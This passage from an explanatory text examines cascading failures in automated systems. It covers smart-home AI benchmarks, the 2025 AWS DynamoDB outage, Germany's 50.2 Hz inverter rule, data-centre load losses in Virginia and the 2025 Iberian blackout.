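A language model can also operate the devices itself. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. A device-control task counted as a success only if the right devices changed and the others didn't. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 85 per cent overall. It carried out 94 per cent of simple commands correctly but only 64 per cent of requests to set up an automation, such as turning on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects movement. Newer models may do better. The gap matters because an owner usually notices at once if a light fails to come on, but may not discover a badly written automation for weeks.

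Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, also found that scheduling was the hardest task for the 18 models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was considerably better at it but took three to five times as long to respond. When an assistant schedules a command in their simulator, the system confirms that it has stored the command but sends no error message if the command later fails. They chose this design because devices in real homes can change state in the meantime. An assistant could therefore truthfully tell the owner at 9 p.m. that it has scheduled the heating for 6 a.m., and if the command then failed, the owner would find out only when the house was cold.

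Neither benchmark has a category for noticing that a new rule conflicts with an old one, so good scores would not show that an assistant can avoid the problems that Ding and Hu found. Researchers are still cautious about trying assistants on real equipment. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), language models controlled both imaginary devices and real ones, such as a light, through the home automation software Home Assistant. The researchers wrote each tool by hand to restrict what the models could do, and left out any device whose failure could be serious.

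### Two updaters and one address record

Many home devices also depend on a distant cloud service. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted services in its northern Virginia region for about 14 and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) describes this region as AWS's most popular. The main source on the failure is AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Outsiders don't have the logs to check this account, but it is detailed, and in it AWS admits several design faults.

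The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address system, which returns a list of numerical addresses. AWS has so many machines that software keeps the addresses up to date. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three others, called enactors, independently put the plans into effect, so that updates can continue if one fails.

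Two enactors interfered with each other just before midnight Pacific time. The plan numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Slow enactor | Fast enactor | Address record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than the one in use | | Plan 9 |
| 2 | Is delayed | Applies plan 20 | Plan 20 |
| 3 | Applies plan 10 | Begins deleting very old plans | Plan 10 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 10 | Empty |

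Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The slow enactor had checked its plan properly, but by step 3 the check was out of date. Deleting old plans was also sensible, as long as none of them was in use. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, so no enactor could apply a newer plan. People had to repair the record by hand.

Perrow had warned that backup devices can cause accidents by adding complexity. This race could not have happened with only one enactor, although a failure of that enactor would have stopped all updates. AWS does not explain why the slow enactor was so delayed, but otherwise the trigger is much better established than in most of the market crashes.

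### Fourteen hours from a fault of less than three

Engineers traced the problem to the address records within 50 minutes and had restored them all by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Most of the outage came after that, as other systems had trouble recovering.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records, but customers still can't start new virtual servers |
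| 5:28 a.m. | New servers begin to start, many without working network connections |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects that healthy equipment is failing its health checks |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing equipment from service |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends |

Virtual servers that were already running kept working. To start new ones, AWS needs a current agreement, called a lease, between its management software and each physical machine. The software used DynamoDB to maintain the leases, so they gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. For example, if requests expire after ten minutes but wait twenty in the queue, the software processes only requests that have already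 expired.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues.

A backlog of network settings then developed. New servers went into service before their settings arrived, so load balancers, the equipment that distributes traffic, could fail health checks even when nothing was wrong with them. An automatic safeguard removed load balancers that failed a check and returned them when they passed the next one. These constant changes overloaded the checking system, which caused the safeguard to remove even more capacity. The precaution was reasonable for each part but made the whole system worse, as when market makers withdraw during a crash. Switching off the safeguard returned the healthy equipment to service.

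Another backup failed at AWS, which had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond. The system instead responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The failure resembles Citigroup's missing price because in both cases a wrong response did more harm than no response would have.

AWS turned off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity the safeguard could remove, to slow incoming work when queues grow long, and to test recovery from a mass expiry of leases.

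### What an owner could see and do

AWS's account of the outage covers services for business customers and does not mention home devices. News reports at the time described Ring doorbells and cameras going offline and Alexa speakers not responding. Some owners of Eight Sleep's mattress covers, which heat and cool a bed, complained that the covers were stuck at an uncomfortable temperature or that the bed would not lie flat.

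The owner of a silent doorbell could check its power and her Wi-Fi, and might restart the router, but restarting it would not help. If the power and Wi-Fi seemed to be working, she could suspect the manufacturer, but little on the device would show that it relied on AWS, let alone on a database in Virginia. Phoning for help might also fail, since some companies run their call centres on an AWS service that was giving callers busy tones and silence. News of a widespread outage was probably her best clue. AWS publishes a full explanation only after a large failure has ended.

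Even with a perfect explanation, the owner could not have repaired anything, though she could have used a key, a wall switch or a button on the device, if it had one. The more useful decisions came earlier, when she chose the device and the manufacturer decided where its rules would run. A thermostat that stores its rule internally can keep heating the house without an internet connection, although the owner may not be able to adjust it from her phone.

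Manufacturers could also have kept copies of their databases in other regions. AWS customers who did so could still reach those copies, although the data were not fully up to date. InfoQ reports that the outage revived arguments about using several regions or leaving public cloud services. Extra regions cost money and add complexity, and they don't remove every shared dependency. A defect in one AWS data service prevented some of its customers in every region from running queries while a login system in Virginia was down.

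The outage also differed from the failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Because that fault was on the computers, staff had to repair many of them by hand, whereas most home devices in 2025 could recover once the cloud service did.

A hijacked device can be harder for its owner to notice than one that stops working. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai assembled a botnet, a group of devices that an outsider controls without their owners' permission. Ding and Hu put its size at over 600,000 devices. The attackers used it to flood other computers with traffic, causing a major internet outage. The hijacked cameras and routers generally kept working normally, so most owners had no reason to suspect that their devices were being used in the attack. Ordinary devices can also affect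 strangers without malicious software, for example when many of them draw electricity at the same moment.

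## Power grids: when many devices follow the same rule

Home appliances that draw electricity at the same moment can affect other customers because everyone on a power grid shares one supply, and the wires store almost no energy. Power stations therefore have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. European grids carry alternating current with a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second, in step with large generators that turn together across the grid. If customers use more than the stations produce, the missing energy comes from the motion of these generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls; if customers use less, both rise. The frequency is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a device in Bavaria can detect a surplus in Portugal.

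Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through equipment, varies across the grid. A machine can stop if the voltage is too low or be damaged if it is too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. A long, lightly loaded line supplies reactive power and raises the voltage around it. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

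Many devices protect themselves by disconnecting when the grid's frequency or voltage goes outside a set range. One device disconnecting has little effect on the grid, but thousands with the same setting can disconnect at once.

### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

Solar panels feed the grid through an inverter, which converts their direct current into alternating current. German rules from 2005 and 2006 required inverters on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, pointed out that solar power was negligible at the time. The rule made sense for a single rooftop system, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power.

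FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German body that writes technical rules for grids, counted about 315,000 solar installations larger than 10 kilowatts that had started up since September 2005. Together they could produce about 9 gigawatts (GW), an average of 29 kilowatts each, so losing one affects the grid about as much as a dozen people boiling kettles. If all of them switched off at once on a sunny day, the grid would lose 9 GW, about three times the fast reserve of roughly 3 GW that grid operators in continental Europe keep.

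Suppose a surplus of 1 GW pushes the frequency up to 50.2 Hz. The inverters remove 9 GW, which turns the surplus into a shortage of 8 GW. Until other equipment responds, the frequency falls at a rate of

frequency × shortage / (2 × energy stored in the turning generators)

If the generators store 1,500 gigawatt-seconds, an invented but plausible figure, the frequency would fall by 50 × 8/3,000, or about 0.13 Hz a second. It would reach 49 Hz, where European grids start cutting off customers automatically, in about nine seconds. Reserves would slow the fall, but they can take 30 seconds to respond fully.

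One remedy in the FNN study was to assign cut-off frequencies at random to different types of inverter. The table compares the original rule with a hypothetical one that spreads the cut-offs evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 Hz.

| Frequency | Solar power lost, same cut-off | Solar power lost, spread cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 50.19 Hz | 0 | 0 |
| 50.20 Hz | 9 GW | Almost none |
| 50.30 Hz | 9 GW | 0.9 GW |
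| 50.50 Hz | 9 GW | 2.7 GW |

If the inverters are set to switch off at different frequencies, the 1 GW surplus disappears at about 50.31 Hz and the remaining inverters can stay on. Another remedy was to have each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises.

The ordinance that required the changes, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), took effect on 26 July 2012 and allowed three years for the work. According to ECOLEX's *System Stability Network Ordinance* (2012), local grid operators had to ensure that the work was done. They needed cooperation from owners, installers and inverter manufacturers, which caused delays. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations* (2014) reported that the retrofit had reached 200,000 installations by August 2014. Installations of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, presumably because a visit to a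 small installation costs nearly as much as a visit to a large one but reduces the risk far less.

Solar inverters in Germany now switch off in stages. Clean Energy Wire reports that this has been compulsory for new inverters across Europe since 2018 and has sometimes helped to steady the grid's frequency. Germany was able to fix the problem before it caused a blackout because the original rule was public and nearly uniform, so anyone who knew the number of panels could calculate their combined effect.

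### Virginia's data centres, 10 July 2024

Nobody outside Virginia's data centres could have done the same calculation for those facilities. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The main account is the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids.

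Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and then tries to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, and each attempt lowered the voltage again, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

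A data centre has backup systems that take over as soon as the voltage drops. In most designs, a battery briefly supplies the computers, and the load (the demand for power) then returns to the grid automatically. Some designs instead use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and in these, staff usually have to switch the load back by hand.

Many of the data centres also had a control that moved the load to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until staff reconnected it. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) called this "3 strikes you're out". At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of load disconnected at once and stayed off the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

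NERC blamed most of the loss on the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and the counters. The times in the table show how much depended on the exact settings. A counter that acted on the fourth dip would have moved the load about five seconds later. One that acted on the fifth would never have moved it, because no one-minute period contained five dips. If the line had tried to reconnect only once, there would have been two dips, too few for the usual counter to act. The grid company had good reason to retry, and the data centres had good reason to treat repeated dips as a sign of worse to come, but neither had planned for how the other's equipment would behave.

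Grid operators saw the load disappear but had not foreseen it, because the counters were inside customers' equipment. None of the grid company's equipment had disconnected the data centres, and NERC learned about the counters by talking to the data centres' owners. Planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of power stations, not of customers on this scale. Power Magazine noted that the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own log, so the owners had little reason to raise the subject.

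The event did little harm. The frequency rose from 60 Hz, the North American standard, to 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. NERC was more concerned about larger events, and about what might happen if a lot of load returned without coordination. AWS had a similar problem in 2025, when its machines all tried to renew their leases after the outage.

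### A larger repeat in 2026

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW of load in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the July event, a mechanical failure disconnected a line in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect too. Total load on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two groups combined, possibly because some load returned or other customers were using more.

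The second group turned a simultaneous response into a feedback loop. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Spain and Portugal, a similar loop involving generators caused a blackout that affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists the panel's 49 members, including one from Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and three from the Spanish regulator. Experts from unaffected countries led the panel, but two of the bodies whose decisions it examined could influence its findings.

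The times below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, across continental Europe |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
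| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

In an oscillation, power surges back and forth across the grid. The first oscillation repeated about every 1.6 seconds and came from the control of converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the electronics that connect plants such as solar farms to the grid. In the second, large regions of Europe swung against each other about every five seconds, a pattern that had occurred before.

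Spanish and French operators calmed both oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These measures left each line carrying less power, so the lines supplied more reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

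Under Spanish rules, the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was a fixed proportion of the power they produced. If that proportion is 20 per cent, plants that reduce their output by 500 MW absorb 100 Mvar less reactive power, whatever the voltage. The plants therefore absorbed less as they reduced output, when absorbing more would have helped hold the voltage down. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing any reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect.

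Spain's grid had little margin between the highest voltage it permitted and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Operators elsewhere in Europe keep their 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. *Iberian Blackout* (2025), from the American research institute EPRI, found that most inverter-based plants on these lines were set to disconnect after about a second at around 11 per cent above normal, or 444 kV. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed or without the required delay.

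Automatic defences then cut off customers as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of power, in which the frequency falls. Cutting off customers can help in a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, so it does not lower a high voltage. The panel found in simulations that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Adding more heavy spinning generators, which many people had proposed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

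### What the control room could not see

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the first transformer to disconnect did so when the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kV, which is within even the stricter European range. The protection could still act because a plant may measure voltage elsewhere in its own network, where it can be higher. An operator watching the grid side would have had no warning. Enlit reports that the panel found this way of measuring voltage to be one of the weaknesses.

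The grid operator mostly could not see generators smaller than 1 MW, such as rooftop solar panels. Suppose a village uses 10 MW and its roofs produce 6 MW. The operator sees only the net demand of 4 MW. If a third of the panels disconnect, net demand rises to 6 MW, and the operator can't tell whether panels have disconnected or people have turned on ovens. Spain's net demand rose by about 317 MW in the minute before the first large disconnection. Investigators attributed part of this rise to rooftop solar, because data from two inverter manufacturers showed panels disconnecting as the voltage rose. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons.

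The operators also could not see in real time how far large generators were from their reactive power targets, according to pv magazine. Several conventional power stations met their target less than 75 per cent of the time and paid no penalty.

Even the official scale for classifying incidents was evidently designed for slower events than the blackout of 28 April 2025. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces the relevant part of the final report, which shows that voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds. The scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not breach any of its criteria either. The scale is for reporting incidents afterwards, though, and isn't an alarm.

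Investigators also had trouble getting data. Portugal and France supplied it promptly, but several Spanish generating companies and local grid companies did not, and some information was still missing when the panel wrote its factual report, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

### Causes and blame in Spain

The panel found no single cause and declined to assign responsibility. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, but that the government and some experts rejected the connection. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). He represents grid operators, but the evidence mostly supports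 him. Renewable plants did make the voltage worse, largely because the rules required them to run at a fixed power factor. They could have helped to control it with equipment that already exists.

After a Senate inquiry, the opposition People's Party held the energy minister and the head of the grid company directly responsible. It cited recordings from the months, weeks and hours before the blackout in which operators discussed voltage problems, according to Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026). The governing Socialists called the blackout "multifactorial" and systemic. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a blackout can have many causes and still follow warnings that somebody should have acted on, as Hopkins argued about Three Mile Island. But operators who knew that voltage was unstable did not necessarily know that the whole peninsula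 could lose power in 90 seconds.

In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, opened about 20 cases against Red Eléctrica and energy companies including Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and Repsol. According to Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores a Red Eléctrica y las grandes energéticas* (2026), the regulator stressed that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to those companies. A company's rule violation can contribute little to a blackout, and solar plants can contribute to one even when they follow every rule.

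Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the regulator expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. The regulator proposed the first fines in December 2026 for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases were classed as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

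### Remedies and what they cost

Varying the settings costs little if manufacturers do it before selling a device, but it is expensive if somebody has to visit 315,000 installations later. It also works only for some problems. In Germany, each inverter that switches off reduces the surplus that triggered it, so spreading the cut-offs lets the process stop early. In Spain, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for those that remained. Spreading those thresholds could slow the cascade but might not stop it, just as crypto traders with different liquidation prices can still lose their positions one after another. In Virginia, the voltage fell far enough to cross any sensible threshold, but varying the number of dips that the counters allowed would have helped.

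The main alternative is ride-through, or staying connected during a short disturbance. The equipment's owner accepts a greater risk of damage or interruption, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid, so voluntary rules may achieve little. Data centres could reduce this conflict by using batteries to power the computers during each dip and then automatically returning the load to the grid. However, the batteries may then be partly empty if a power cut follows.

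NERC's standards do not yet apply to data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to draft the first enforceable standards for them by the end of the year. PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concluded that NERC "must act now", almost two years after it set up a task force on the subject.

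The panel recommended that Spain's generators respond to voltage directly, that its reactors switch automatically and that the country keep to the narrower European voltage range. These changes require new equipment or settings, and a larger reserve of reactive power that will sit idle most of the time. More automatic control also adds risk, since the first oscillation that day came from converter controls. Careful testing can reduce this risk, but only if engineers know how nearby controllers are set.

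Better measurement can help find dangerous settings before a disturbance. It would not have let people stop the Spanish cascade by hand, because only about 78 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the point of no return, and the last 2 GW or so was lost in about 20 of those seconds. The panel wants operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, though its recommendations are voluntary. *Data Center Load Loss* (Bauer, 2025) calls for a full understanding of how every data centre responds to a disturbance. This work would require metering small generators or modelling them well, and persuading companies to share details they consider private.

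### How far the comparison with markets holds

Inverters can all react to grid frequency without exchanging messages, just as trading programs can all react to a price. Identical reactions are dangerous in both power grids and markets, as the experiments with AI traders also showed. Hidden settings are dangerous too. PJM could not add up the dip counters in Virginia, just as a crypto trader could not add up other people's liquidation limits on every exchange.

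A grid failure is easier to explain afterwards than a market crash, because engineers know the physical laws that connect power, frequency and voltage. The Spanish panel could add a larger reserve of reactive power to a model and calculate whether the cascade would still have happened. Nobody can do this with comparable confidence for the market crash of 6 May 2010, because no law determines the price at which frightened buyers return. The grid calculation still depends on knowing what equipment is connected and how its owners have configured it, which is why the missing Spanish data mattered so much.

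An inverter set to switch off at 50.2 Hz does so regardless of what neighbouring inverters are about to do. Engineers can therefore publish the settings, find the problem and fix it without the inverters adapting to the fix. Publishing traders' limits, by contrast, could change them, because a trader who expects others to sell at $90 may sell at $91.

The devices' owners, however, respond to incentives. Power Magazine's account of the final report lists market schedules among the reasons for rapid changes in Spanish generators' output. A solar farm may reduce its output because the price has dropped, and if many do so in the same minute, the price drop changes the voltage on the grid.
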